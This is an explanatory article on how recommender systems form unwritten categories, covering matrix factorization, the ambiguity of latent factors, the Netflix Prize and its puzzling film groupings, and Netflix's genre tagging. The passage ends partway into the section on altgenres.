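# Unanticipated categories in recommendation systems and what engineers know about them

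## How a recommender forms categories that nobody wrote

A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that ranks items for each person by the response it predicts from that person. The items can be films, songs, groceries, posts or adverts, and the response can be a star rating, a click, a purchase or time spent watching. Online shops, streaming services and social networks use recommenders because their catalogues are too large for anyone to look through.

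To rank well, a recommender has to treat some items, and some people, as similar. Editors can specify these similarities with lists and tags, but many recommenders also infer them from records of what people did, and the resulting groupings may not match anything an editor had in mind. An emergent category is a grouping of items or people that a system acts on but no designer specified. Some of the best-documented cases come from Netflix, Spotify, Facebook and Twitter (now X), and all of them rely on a few techniques that are simpler than people tend to assume.

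### Written and learned categories

The Music Genome Project, which the internet radio service Pandora uses to choose songs, is a good example of a system with categories written by people. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes how a trained analyst scores each song on hundreds of musical characteristics, and the service matches songs to listeners by those scores. Each characteristic is defined before any song is scored. If a listener wants to know why two songs ended up together, someone at the company can point to the scores they share. The method requires a lot of work from analysts, and it cannot take account of a quality that none of them thought of.

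Collaborative filtering recommends items based on patterns in who chose what, without using descriptions of the items. It uses a table with a row for each person, a column for each item, and an entry wherever a person rated or chose an item. Nothing in the table records what a film is about. The simplest methods look for neighbours, people who liked the same things. If Joe likes three films, the system finds other people who liked the same three, and if all of them also liked *Saving Private Ryan*, it puts that film at the top of Joe's list. Koren and colleagues judge collaborative filtering generally more accurate than matching by description, but with one standing weakness, the "cold start". The method can't recommend a film that nobody has rated yet, because the film's column is empty.

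Once the table of ratings is large enough, written descriptions may add very little. From 2006 to 2009, Netflix ran a public contest, the Netflix Prize, for better predictions of its customers' film ratings. Contestants could use any outside database about films. Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, report that none of the top contestants ended up using one, and that outside information did not improve accuracy, except possibly for more exact release dates. They suggest that the 100 million ratings already served as a proxy for this information, meaning data that stand in for an attribute the system never received. This is a plausible guess. If it is right, the ratings already contained much of what the models could have learned from a film encyclopedia, although nobody had entered that information.

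### Matrix factorization

Neighbour methods keep their likenesses in plain view, since an engineer can print the list of neighbours. Matrix factorization, the method that came to dominate the Netflix Prize, compresses them. It gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Each position in the list is a latent factor, a coordinate that training fills in from the data and leaves without a name. Koren and colleagues put the usual number of factors at 20 to 100. To predict how user $u$ will rate item $i$, the system multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results, an operation called the dot product:

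$$\hat r_{ui} = q_i^\top p_u$$

Here $p_u$ is the user's embedding and $q_i$ is the item's. Each coordinate raises the predicted rating if its values in the two embeddings have the same sign and lowers it if the signs differ, with a larger effect when the values are large.

Training means finding numbers that reproduce the known ratings. The system minimizes this quantity:

$$\min_{q,\,p}\sum_{(u,i)\in\kappa}\Big[\left(r_{ui}-q_i^\top p_u\right)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert q_i\rVert^2+\lVert p_u\rVert^2\right)\Big]$$

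The set $\kappa$ contains the user–item pairs with a known rating $r_{ui}$. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is the regularization term, which penalizes large numbers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this term, the model could match a viewer's three known ratings exactly by using large numbers that predict nonsense for a fourth film. This is a real risk because the table is nearly empty. The Netflix data covered 480,189 users and 17,770 films, and 98.8 per cent of the cells had no rating.

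One common way to do the minimizing is to start from random numbers and go through the ratings one at a time. For each rating the program computes the error $e_{ui}=r_{ui}-q_i^\top p_u$ and nudges both embeddings to make that error smaller:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i+\gamma\,(e_{ui}\,p_u-\lambda q_i),\qquad p_u \leftarrow p_u+\gamma\,(e_{ui}\,q_i-\lambda p_u)$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. Another way is to hold the films' numbers fixed while solving for the users', then swap, and repeat. Google's *Collaborative filtering*, a page from a course for programmers, uses this alternation to show why groupings appear. With the films fixed, two users with similar tastes get similar embeddings, because similar numbers are what fit their ratings. With the users fixed, films that similar users liked land close together for the same reason. Nothing else is needed to bring two films together, and no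 step in the procedure consults a synopsis.

Working systems add a correction for averages. Suppose the mean rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated half a star above the mean, and Joe is a critical viewer who gives 0.3 stars less than most people. The baseline guess for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is then 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars, and the dot product only has to account for the difference between this guess and his actual rating. Because separate terms cover each film's general popularity and each viewer's general harshness, the factors capture who likes which films more or less than the baseline.

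### Six viewers and four films

A small example needs only one factor. Six viewers have rated some of four films, A to D, and the average rating is 3 stars.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Viewer's learned number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | – | 2 |
| Viewer 2 | 4 | 2 | – | 2 | 1 |
| Viewer 3 | 5 | – | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Viewer 4 | 1 | 5 | – | 5 | −2 |
| Viewer 5 | – | 4 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
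| Viewer 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | – | −1 |
| **Film's learned number** | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | |

Each predicted rating is 3 plus the product of the viewer's number and the film's number. The ten learned numbers reproduce all eighteen known ratings and also predict the missing ones. Viewer 1 should give film D one star (3 + 2 × −1), and viewer 6 should give it four.

The first steps of training already show the films parting. Let viewer 1 start at 0.5, film A at 0.4 and film B at 0.3, with $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.1. Viewer 1 rated film A two stars above average, while the starting numbers predict only 0.2 above, so the error is 1.8. The update lifts film A to about 0.49 and the viewer to about 0.57. The next rating, film B at two stars below average, pulls film B down from 0.3 to about 0.17. After enough passes A and C sit on one side of zero and B and D on the other. (The table leaves out the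 regularization term, which would shrink the predictions slightly, and it fixes the scale for readability. Doubling all the viewers' numbers and halving all the films' would change nothing, and neither would reversing every sign.)

The factor that separates A and C from B and D has no name. The program stores it as position one in a list. Suppose somebody looks the films up and finds that A is a black-and-white courtroom drama from the 1950s, C is a black-and-white comedy from the same decade, and B and D are recent superhero films. The factor could be named "old versus new", "black-and-white versus colour" or "few special effects versus many". The eighteen ratings give no basis for choosing among these names, because all three sort the four films the same way. A fifth film might help. If viewers' ratings put a new black-and-white drama beside the superhero films, that fits "old versus new"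 but counts against the other two names. Any name for a factor is a hypothesis of this sort, and the recommender works just as well if the name is wrong or missing.

It is easier to name factors too neatly when the items are real titles. *Latent Factor Models*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, simulates ratings by 120 viewers of six well-known films and recovers two factors from them. It interprets the first as separating mob films from romances and the second as separating films with Al Pacino from films without him. The signs of the weights fit those names, but the sizes on the first factor fit less well. *Goodfellas* (0.58) and *Scent of a Woman* (−0.57) have weights about twice as large as those of the other four films. These two are the only mob film without Pacino and the only Pacino film that isn't about the mob, so the "mob" factor also partly reflects whether Pacino is in the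 film.

The chapter then fits eight factors to MovieLens, a public collection of real film ratings. It names the first factor by looking at the films at its extremes. *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Taxi Driver* are at one end and *Armageddon*, *Pearl Harbor* and *Con Air* are at the other, so the chapter describes the factor as dark classics versus Hollywood blockbusters. For one end of the second factor, it proposes big-budget historical and fantasy sagas. That label suits the three *Lord of the Rings* films and *Dances with Wolves* but fits *The Matrix*, which is also among the five most extreme films, only loosely. The chapter leaves naming the other six factors as an exercise for students.

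### From vectors to clusters

A factor is a sliding scale, but most people expect a category to have members, which clustering provides. K-means, a common clustering method, places K points among the embeddings, assigns each item to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its items, and repeats until the assignments settle. The engineer chooses K and the measure of distance, and the algorithm determines the boundaries. *One Hierarchy, Two Systems* (Xu, Saboo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash clusters products this way in three rounds. A language model first turns each product's name, brand and size into an embedding, and K-means sorts the embeddings into 512 groups. The program then subtracts each group's centre from its members and runs K-means on the remainders, and does this once more. Each product gets three code numbers, and products that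 share more of the leading numbers tend to be more alike. DoorDash also has a taxonomy written by experts, but the team found it too coarse for personal ranking. In an offline test, a new ranking model beat the existing one by 2.1 per cent on a standard measure without the codes and by 7.0 per cent with them. The embeddings came from product descriptions, so a system can form unwritten categories even without behavioural data.

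Clusters of people work the same way, and one person can belong to several. *PinnerSage* (2020) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest replaced the single embedding per user with a set of clusters, so that the recommender could represent several distinct interests for each user. Groupings based on behaviour also change over time. *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (2026) warns that in music and video, where fashions change quickly, embeddings from behaviour can drift enough that the same item soon gets a different cluster code.

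Which items count as "near" each other depends partly on settings that nobody chose with categories in mind. A popular measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, written at Netflix, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved that under one common form of regularization, an engineer can stretch the item embeddings along some factors and shrink the user embeddings to match, which changes the similarities but none of the predictions. In one extreme case, each item resembles only itself. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and found that equally legitimate solutions gave very different similarities between items. The regularization term in the formula above penalizes user and item embeddings separately, which removes this freedom to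 stretch, though the axes can still rotate. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the similarities it determines are the best ones in practice.

A reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), argues that the training is at fault and proves that the ambiguity disappears if training keeps every embedding at length one. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the Netflix paper had already recommended training on cosine similarity directly. Its warning still applies to any team that trains embeddings for one purpose and later clusters them for another.

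### Why neural recommenders still rest on embeddings

Recommenders have grown enormously since 2009, and the largest now use transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, but they still use embeddings. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes a Netflix model with a core of one billion parameters, trained on about two trillion units of recorded behaviour. The transformer condenses a viewer's history into a vector, each title has its own vector, and the score is the dot product of the two, as it was in the Netflix Prize. A title's vector combines an embedding learned from behaviour with features from language models, a database of facts about titles, and human annotations, so the model can score a film that nobody has watched yet. Written categories are one input among several, and training determines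 how much weight they get. In most industrial systems, every item has its own row in a trainable lookup table. *OCP* (2026) describes such tables growing from millions of rows to billions, and *Compress, Cross and Scale* (2026) notes that they typically hold most of the parameters in one standard family of models.

### Unspecified, unanticipated, unexplained

A category that nobody wrote may still be one that engineers expected and can explain. Being unwritten, unexpected and unexplained are easy to confuse, but a category can have any one of these properties without the others.

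A category is unspecified if nobody wrote it. Koren and colleagues count a factor that runs from comedy to drama among the obvious ones, but it is still unspecified if the recommender learns it from ratings.

A recommender can group items in ways nobody expected. "Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems" describes a factorization of the Netflix ratings that placed *Annie Hall* next to *Citizen Kane*. The pair seems odd at first, but both films are admired classics by famous directors.

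A category is unexplained if nobody can say why it is there. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that some factors can be "completely uninterpretable". An engineer can print the films at both ends of such a factor and still be unable to explain it.

Every emergent category is unspecified by definition, so the first property does not distinguish one case from another. The second depends on the observer, since a film historian might have predicted a grouping that surprised the engineers. The third can change, because a category without an explanation today may get one when somebody checks the right data. Naming a category does not explain it. "Black-and-white films" might correctly describe the factor in the miniature example without explaining why three of the six viewers like them, which is a question about the viewers.

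### What the engineer knows

An engineer who cannot name any of the factors still knows a great deal about the system, starting with the data. The Netflix Prize data consisted of 100,480,507 dated ratings. But an engineer can have the data without knowing how they came about. Feuerverger and colleagues point out that average ratings rose markedly from around the start of 2004, and that nobody outside the company could tell whether the cause was a change in what the stars meant, a new recommender, different customers or something else.

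The engineer also knows the objective and the code, and sometimes the public does too. On January 20, 2026, X released the code that ranks its main feed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X (2026) describes the procedure in the notes to a version from May. The system finds candidate posts from accounts the user does not follow by taking the dot product of user and post embeddings. A transformer estimates the probability of fifteen actions, from liking a post to reporting it, and a weighted sum of those probabilities gives the score. The company writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". A separate service still uses written categories for tasks such as spam detection and policy enforcement. A reader of the code can trace how a post is retrieved and ranked, but the coordinates of the post's embedding have no labels.

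The code does not completely determine the result. Feuerverger and colleagues trained factorizations of the Netflix data from different random starting numbers and got slightly different solutions, though rarely bad ones.

Finally, the engineer knows how accurately the system predicts ratings. The Netflix Prize measured this by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. On a set of held-out ratings, predicting each film's average rating gave an error of 1.0528 stars, and a matrix factorization reduced it to 0.9167. The error depends only on the predicted and actual ratings, so a factorization whose factors all have convincing names can get the same score as one whose factors nobody can interpret.

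## The Netflix Prize: film groupings their authors could not explain

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post, and its recommender, Cinematch, predicted how many stars each subscriber would give each film. The company's researchers had read about many other prediction methods, but academics had tried these only on public data sets of a few million ratings. Netflix had about a billion, so testing all the methods would have taken a small team a long time. Reed Hastings, the chief executive, suggested a contest. *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009) tells the story from both sides, as Jim Bennett worked at Netflix, while Robert Bell, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky entered the contest from AT&T's research laboratory.

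Netflix opened the contest on October 2, 2006, offering a million dollars to the first team to beat Cinematch's error by 10 per cent. Contestants received the 100 million ratings that subscribers had given between October 1998 and December 2005, and had to predict another 2,817,131 that only Netflix knew. Cinematch's error was 0.9514 stars, so the target was 0.8563. Teams could submit predictions once a day, and a public leaderboard showed their scores. In any year when nobody reached the target, the leader received $50,000. Koren and colleagues report that more than 48,000 teams from 182 countries downloaded the data.

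It took almost three years. The AT&T team led after the first year with an improvement of 8.43 per cent. It then joined with another team, and together they led after the second year with 9.46 per cent. In July 2009 two merged teams tied, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted its predictions 20 minutes earlier, according to *Rasch Lessons from the Netflix® Prize Challenge Competition*, by a member of the losing team. Copeland (2009) reported in *Box office boffo for brainiacs* that the seven winners collected their cheque in New York that September.

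### How factorization spread

Less than a month into the contest, an entrant using the name Simon Funk jumped to fourth place with matrix factorization, a method that improved on Cinematch by 3.88 per cent. Funk described the method in a public blog post titled "Try This at Home" in December 2006, and many contestants tried it.

Funk's own explanation, in an interview by Piatetsky-Shapiro (2007), in *Interview with Simon Funk*, builds the model up one factor at a time. Take a column $A$ with one number per film and a row $B$ with one number per viewer. Multiplying them gives a full table of predictions, and the program looks for the $A$ and $B$ whose table comes closest to the real ratings $T$. It then subtracts that table from the ratings and repeats the search on what is left over:

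$$T \approx AB + CD + \dots$$

Each pair explains less than the one before, because the procedure takes the "biggest bite first". As an illustration, Funk suggested that $A$ might measure how much action a film contains and $B$ how much each viewer likes action, but the program has no instruction to measure either. Funk had expected only to match Netflix's baseline and was surprised to do so much better.

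Some statisticians were also surprised, but that Netflix hadn't already tried this approach. The sociologist Kieran Healy (2008), in *Netflix Weirdness*, asked how the company could have failed to look for a few underlying dimensions, which he considered about the most obvious thing to do with a table of this sort. Readers of the post gave a partial answer. The textbook technique, singular value decomposition, needs a number in every cell, but about 99 per cent of the Netflix cells were empty, and an empty cell doesn't mean zero stars. Funk's program avoided the problem by measuring its error only on the ratings that existed.

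Koren and colleagues write that their winning entries combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from factorizations, and that other leading teams relied on the same methods. By the end of the contest, many people were therefore training similar models on the same data, and some of them looked up which films the factors had grouped.

### Two factors that made sense

In the best-known description of these groupings, Koren and colleagues plotted selected films on the first two factors from a factorization of the Netflix data. The first factor ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience (*Half Baked*, *Freddy vs. Jason*) to dramas and comedies with serious undertones and strong female leads (*Sophie's Choice*, *Moonstruck*). The second ran from quirky, critically praised independent films (*Punch-Drunk Love*, *I Heart Huckabees*) to formulaic mainstream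 ones (*Armageddon*, *Runaway Bride*).

The corners of the plot also made sense. *Kill Bill* and *Natural Born Killers*, both arty and violent, were in the corner between independent and lowbrow films. *The Sound of Music* was in the opposite corner, among serious, female-led crowd-pleasers. *The Wizard of Oz* was close to the middle.

These names are convincing, but people chose them using what they knew about the films. The contest data did not include viewers' age or sex, so when Koren and colleagues connect the first factor with a male audience, they are reasoning from what *Half Baked* is like and whom it was made for. They may well be right, but nobody could have confirmed it from the ratings. Closeness on the plot can also mislead, since the plot shows only two factors. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* are close together there, but the third factor separates them.

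Bell and colleagues wrote that a model might use 20 to 40 factors and that some "may not be interpretable by humans at all". The group included members of the winning team and a Netflix employee, and it published this before anyone had won the prize. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reprinted the sentence when it reported the award.

### Joan of Arc and the wrestling video

On November 23, 2008, the *New York Times Magazine* published an article on the contest by the journalist Clive Thompson, who had visited several teams. Thompson reported that some of the groupings made sense to the contestants, such as one that seemed to capture a kind of nerdiness in a set of science fiction films. Many others had become so obscure that the teams could not explain them.

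Martin Chabbert, half of a two-man Canadian team that later joined the winners, showed Thompson a list of titles that his factorization had found to be similar. Two were period dramas, *Joan of Arc* and an adaptation of Dickens's *Bleak House*. The others Thompson named were a comedy, *It Had to Be You*, and a professional wrestling video, *W.W.E.: SummerSlam 2004*. Thompson could not work out what the titles had in common. Chabbert assured him that the factorization scored 4 per cent better than Cinematch, and Thompson concluded that it had to be doing something right. Volinsky suggested that such methods find things people "would never, ever think of", and Thompson added that the machine might understand something about viewers that the viewers themselves don't.

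Brendan O'Connor, who wrote a blog about statistics and machine learning, didn't accept that step. O'Connor (2008) wrote in *Netflix Prize* that the grouping could be a "genuine grouping error", and that the 4 per cent gain could have come from better groupings elsewhere in the model. O'Connor also complained that the article repeated many claims without the measurements expected on such a data-heavy subject.

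Arithmetic strengthens O'Connor's already strong objection. The 4 per cent describes the whole factorization, across every film and factor. Suppose the four titles had 10,000 of the 100 million ratings. If their errors were of ordinary size, perfect predictions for all four would reduce the total squared error by only about one part in ten thousand. The model could therefore have got this group completely wrong and still have beaten Cinematch by 4 per cent. A model's accuracy also need not come entirely from groupings, because Koren and colleagues note that the corrections for generous viewers and popular films capture much of the pattern in ratings.

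Chabbert also presumably had many lists to choose from, and a puzzling one makes a better story than a list of science fiction films. Koren and colleagues chose which films to put on their plot, probably to make the factors easy to understand. Neither example shows what share of the factors made sense. Thompson's remark that many of the groupings were obscure is more relevant to that question, but it doesn't include a count.

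### What would settle it

O'Connor recommended evaluating such algorithms systematically. An engineer could easily test this group by using the model to predict withheld ratings of the four titles, then repeating the predictions with the part of the model that groups them switched off, for example by setting that factor to zero for these four. If the predictions get worse, the grouping reflects a real pattern in what people like. If they stay the same or improve, the grouping is an accident of training and needs no explanation.

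A second check is to retrain the model from new random starting values on a different half of the viewers and see whether it groups the four titles together again. Thompson mentions neither check in his account of the list.

Unpopular titles would make both tests harder. If 1,000 people had rated the wrestling video and 2,000 had rated *Bleak House*, and the two audiences were unrelated, only about four of the 480,189 subscribers would have rated both. A model could still link the two through other titles that both audiences had rated, but there would be little evidence for the link. With 17,770 titles and dozens of factors, a few strange coincidences are likely.

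If the group did pass, though, it would be a real category without an explanation, and the next step would be to examine the accounts behind the ratings. John Holbo, commenting on Healy's post, suggested that several people might be sharing an account. If a mother gives five stars to *Sex and the City*, a father to *Hellboy 2* and their daughters to *Barbie Swan Lake*, they appear in the data as one subscriber who loves all three. Another reader reported rating films on behalf of whoever in the family had watched them. Shared accounts could plausibly explain why a wrestling video, a romantic comedy and a Dickens serial were grouped together.

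A commenter who had written about the contest for *Wired* replied that neither Netflix nor the contestants considered shared accounts a substantial obstacle. That judgement was about overall accuracy, and a small effect on average can still produce a few odd groups. Koren and colleagues list a change in which household member is rating as one reason an account's ratings drift. The ratings were dated, so a contestant could have checked whether the accounts that liked both the wrestling and the Dickens tended to rate them in separate sessions. Such a pattern would have been some evidence, though not proof, that two people were involved.

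### Turning the axes

Individual factors may also have no meaning even when the data are good and the factorization predicts well, because the prediction formula does not determine where the axes lie.

Suppose a model with two factors gives one viewer the numbers (1.5, 0.5), a wrestling video (2, 0), and a costume drama (0, 2). The wrestling video scores 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 3 for this viewer, and the costume drama scores 1. The first factor is easy to name as wrestling and the second as costume drama. We can now rotate all three vectors by 45 degrees.

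| | Original numbers | After a 45-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 1.41) |
| Wrestling video | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Costume drama | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| Score of the wrestling video | 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Score of the costume drama | 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 |

Every number in the embeddings has changed, and the scores are the same. This holds for any number of factors and any angle. If $R$ is a rotation, then $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and so

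$$(Rq_i)^\top(Rp_u)=q_i^\top R^\top R\,p_u=q_i^\top p_u.$$

The regularization term doesn't distinguish between the two versions either, so training doesn't favor one over the other. The term is an L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the numbers, and a rotation doesn't change that sum. The viewer's squares add up to 2.5 before the rotation (2.25 + 0.25) and 2.5 after it (0.5 + 2), and each film's add up to 4 both times.

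An engineer would find the turned factors harder to name. Both films now have 1.41 on the second factor, so a list of the films with the highest values on it would put the wrestling video next to the costume drama, and the engineer would wonder what they share. In the model they share nothing, because their vectors are still at right angles, as they were before the turn. They appear together because the list ranks films along one particular line.

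Chabbert's list could have arisen in this way, but only if it came from one end of a single factor. If Chabbert instead asked the program for the nearest neighbours of *Joan of Arc*, rotating the axes would not have changed the list, because rotation doesn't change the distances between films. Thompson's description of the films as sharing some similarity fits either procedure.

Some training methods do fix the axes. Funk's program learns its factors one at a time, so the first accounts for as much of the variation in the ratings as possible, the second accounts for as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. A true singular value decomposition of a complete table also orders its factors by the variation they explain, and the factors are unique apart from their signs unless two explain equal amounts. Thompson wrote that Chabbert's model was a singular value decomposition, but contestants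 also used that name for factorizations trained on the incomplete table, and the axes of those factorizations may or may not have a fixed order.

Even fixed axes may not match a human idea. Suppose that in the two-factor example, tastes for wrestling and costume drama vary equally, and people who like one tend to dislike the other. The first factor, which explains most of the variation, is then the contrast between the two. The second factor has to be at right angles to the first, so it measures liking for both, and its top end again mixes wrestling with costume drama. This factor correctly measures something about the audience, but anyone who reads its top end as a type of film will be puzzled.

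This may be partly why the first two factors in the plot by Koren and colleagues were so easy to interpret. People are likely to already have words for very large differences in taste, such as the one between fans of independent film and fans of blockbusters. Later factors divide up what remains and are less likely to match a familiar distinction.

Analysts can also choose the axes for readability after training. Varimax, which psychologists have long used on questionnaires, rotates the axes until each factor has large values for a few items and near-zero values for the rest. A reader of Healy's post suggested trying it on the Netflix factors. It might have produced better lists, but the predictions would have been identical, so no one could have established from the ratings alone that the readable factors were the real ones.

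### Stretching the axes

Rotation doesn't change how close two films are, so comparing films can be safer than interpreting single factors. But cosine similarity can still be an unreliable measure of closeness, because some training methods leave an engineer free to stretch the axes, as Steck and colleagues proved.

For the same viewer at (1.5, 0.5), two new films at (2, 1) and (2, −1) have predicted ratings of 3.5 and 2.5. Their cosine similarity is 0.6, so they look fairly alike. Dividing every film's first number by four and multiplying every viewer's first number by four changes the films to (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) and the viewer to (6, 0.5). The predicted ratings are still 3.5 and 2.5, but the films' cosine similarity is now −0.6, so they look more opposite than alike.

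The usual penalty, applied to viewers and films separately, would rule out the stretched version here, because the viewer's sum of squares has risen from 2.5 to 36.25 while each film's has fallen only from 5 to 1.25. The freedom to stretch exists when the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of embeddings. Steck and colleagues point out that in linear models this second form is equivalent to dropout, a common technique that hides random parts of the input during training, and that it often gives better predictions on new data. An engineer who picks it for accuracy may unintentionally change which films appear similar.

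Most Netflix Prize factorizations used something like the separate penalty, so this result doesn't explain Chabbert's list and is more of a warning about later systems. Steck and colleagues proved their results for simple linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because different layers can have different penalties, each of which affects the scale of the numbers. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, the 2026 reply to their paper, agrees about deep networks and adds that rescaling all the vectors to length one after training doesn't fix the problem, since their directions are already distorted.

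One remedy that Steck and colleagues suggest would have been useful in 2008. An engineer can compare the ratings that the model predicts for two films across all viewers, instead of comparing the films' embeddings. Turning or stretching the embeddings doesn't change those predictions. If the model predicted that the same people would like *SummerSlam 2004* and *Bleak House*, beyond what their general popularity would suggest, then it did treat the two as alike, and it would be worth asking why. If it didn't, the list came from how somebody interpreted the numbers. Checking whether the model is right about the viewers would still take new ratings.

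### Hundreds of models at once

The discussion so far concerns a single factorization. The programs at the top of the leaderboard blended many models, which made them much harder to interpret. When Thompson wrote that Volinsky admitted his team's program had become a black box, he meant the combined program, with its scores of algorithms, rather than a single puzzling factor.

In its simplest form a blend is a weighted sum. If model $k$ predicts $\hat r^{(k)}_{ui}$ for viewer $u$ and film $i$, the final prediction is

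$$\hat r_{ui}=\sum_k w_k\,\hat r^{(k)}_{ui},$$

with weights $w_k$ that the team fits on ratings it has set aside. Bell and colleagues used 107 sets of predictions in this way in October 2007. The reason for doing so is that different models make different mistakes. Their neighbour methods worked best with 50 or fewer similar films and so ignored much of what a viewer had rated. Factorizations used all of it but were bad at noticing strong links among a few closely related films, such as the three parts of *The Lord of the Rings*. Lecture notes by Murray (2018) give another case. Restricted Boltzmann machines, a kind of small neural network, did not beat well-tuned factorizations on the Netflix data, but averaging the two did better than either.

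Averaging two models' predictions can reduce error even when the models make similar mistakes. If two unbiased models each have an error of 0.90 stars and the correlation between their errors is 0.9, their average has an error of about 0.877. This improvement required no new idea about films, and it was large for a contest in which the first year's winner led by 8.43 to 8.38 per cent.

The drawback is that a blend has no single set of groupings, since two films can be neighbours in one model and far apart in the next. A linear blend of factorizations alone would amount to one very long factorization. With a hundred models of 50 factors each, every film would have 5,000 numbers, and many of the factors would be slightly different versions of one another, along different axes. A blend that also included neighbour methods and neural networks would no longer be a single factorization. An engineer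 could print every term in the sum that produced a subscriber's prediction of 4.1 stars, but the full list would explain almost nothing.

The winners publicly documented their models in three parts, including *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) and *The Pragmatic Theory solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Piotte and Chabbert, 2009). The people who couldn't explain the groupings had written the programs and could describe how they worked.

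Bell and colleagues write that the largest gains came from relatively few methods, and that a few well-chosen ones are enough for an excellent practical system. Netflix seems to have agreed. By May 2009 it was testing an improved recommender that used the AT&T team's discoveries, but it never adopted the final winning algorithm, the least readable program of the contest. EEJournal's *Netflix never used Its $1 million algorithm due to engineering costs* reports that Netflix decided against it because the benefit didn't justify the engineering work and because the business was moving from posted DVDs to streaming.

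### Eight yes-or-no attributes

In *A transparent approach to data representation* (2023), Cornell University physicists Deyo and Elser looked at how well one small, readable model could do on the same ratings. They describe each viewer by a few attributes, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent, and give each film one weight per attribute. If a film's weight for an attribute is +0.5, viewers who have that attribute should rate the film half a star higher than otherwise similar viewers who lack it. As in the contest models, they first subtract the averages for films and viewers.

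They saved effort by training on the films that divide viewers most. They ranked all 17,770 films by the squared error that results from using a film's average rating as the prediction for every viewer, and the top 148 accounted for 20 per cent of the total. The program worked out every viewer's attributes from those 148 films alone, then fitted weights for the others.

In a version with eight attributes, Deyo and Elser looked at the films with extreme weights. For the first attribute, *Fight Club* (−0.67) and *Gone in 60 Seconds* (−0.62) were at one end and *Miss Congeniality* and *My Big Fat Greek Wedding* (both 0.58) were at the other. Deyo and Elser proposed the name "not a young male". For the second, *Lost in Translation* (−1.24) and *Punch-Drunk Love* (−0.93) were at one end and *Miss Congeniality* (0.81) was again at the other, which suggested a dislike of quirkiness.

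These are nearly the same two distinctions that Koren and colleagues described in 2009. A different algorithm, which learned its attributes from less than one per cent of the films, found them again, so they are probably real patterns in the ratings and not products of one method. The names still fit imperfectly. *Dirty Dancing* has a weight of −0.42 on the first attribute, between *The Rock* and *Lethal Weapon 4*, which is strange if the attribute separates young men from everyone else.

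Restricting viewers to ones and zeros also limits rotation, because turning (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which the model doesn't allow. But Deyo and Elser's eight attributes are still only one of several readable descriptions of the audience. They acknowledge that the weights change from one run to the next, and that an attribute in one run can be roughly a mixture of several from another.

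Each doubling of the number of attributes lowered the error by about 0.01 stars. At around 16 or 32 attributes, the error on the full data set fell below the prize winners' 0.856, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the winners had to predict hidden ratings and this model was tested largely on ratings already used to fit it. On a subset that Netflix had selected to resemble the hidden ratings, the model's error was several per cent higher, a large difference in this contest. That error was about the same as that of a restricted Boltzmann machine with hundreds of features. Deyo and Elser say they wanted a compact description and weren't trying to win, and 32 yes-or-no answers per viewer do remarkably well for that purpose.

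A model like this is unlikely to help explain Chabbert's list. It learns its attributes from popular films that people disagree about, so a wrestling video or a Dickens serial would receive weights on attributes learned from *Fight Club* and *Lost in Translation*. If the four titles shared a rare quality, a model with eight attributes would be too small to represent it.

Hastings told Thompson in 2008 that Netflix was considering paying film lovers to watch all 100,000 titles in its library and describe each one in pages of adjectives. O'Connor first welcomed the idea as a new source of data, but then had doubts in a comment under the post. O'Connor reasoned that if two films share something that affects who likes them, the ratings ought to show it already, except for films that few people have rated. Netflix went on to pay people to tag its films and built its later genre labels from their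 tags.

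## Netflix's genre labels and the Raymond Burr puzzle

Netflix began tagging its films in 2006, the year it opened the prize contest. The contestants worked mainly from ratings, but Todd Yellin, later vice-president of product, wanted a description of every film. *How Netflix Reverse Engineered Hollywood* (Madrigal, 2014), an article in *The Atlantic*, reports that Yellin and a few engineers spent months writing a guide to describing films, which they called "Netflix Quantum Theory". Netflix then paid people to watch films and tag them, and gave them a 36-page training document so that they would tag consistently.

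Many of the tags are scores from 1 to 5. Every film gets a score for romance, even if it isn't a romantic film. Taggers also rate how gory a film is, how happily it ends and how socially acceptable its main characters are. They record the plot, the locations and the lead characters' jobs as well.

### From tags to 76,897 names

Netflix's engineers wrote rules that combine these tags into names for rows of films, such as "Emotional Fight-the-System Documentaries". Employees call these altgenres. Some of the words in them also come from rules. For example, a program, rather than a tagger, labels a film "feel-good" if it has a certain set of tags, the most important of which is a happy ending.

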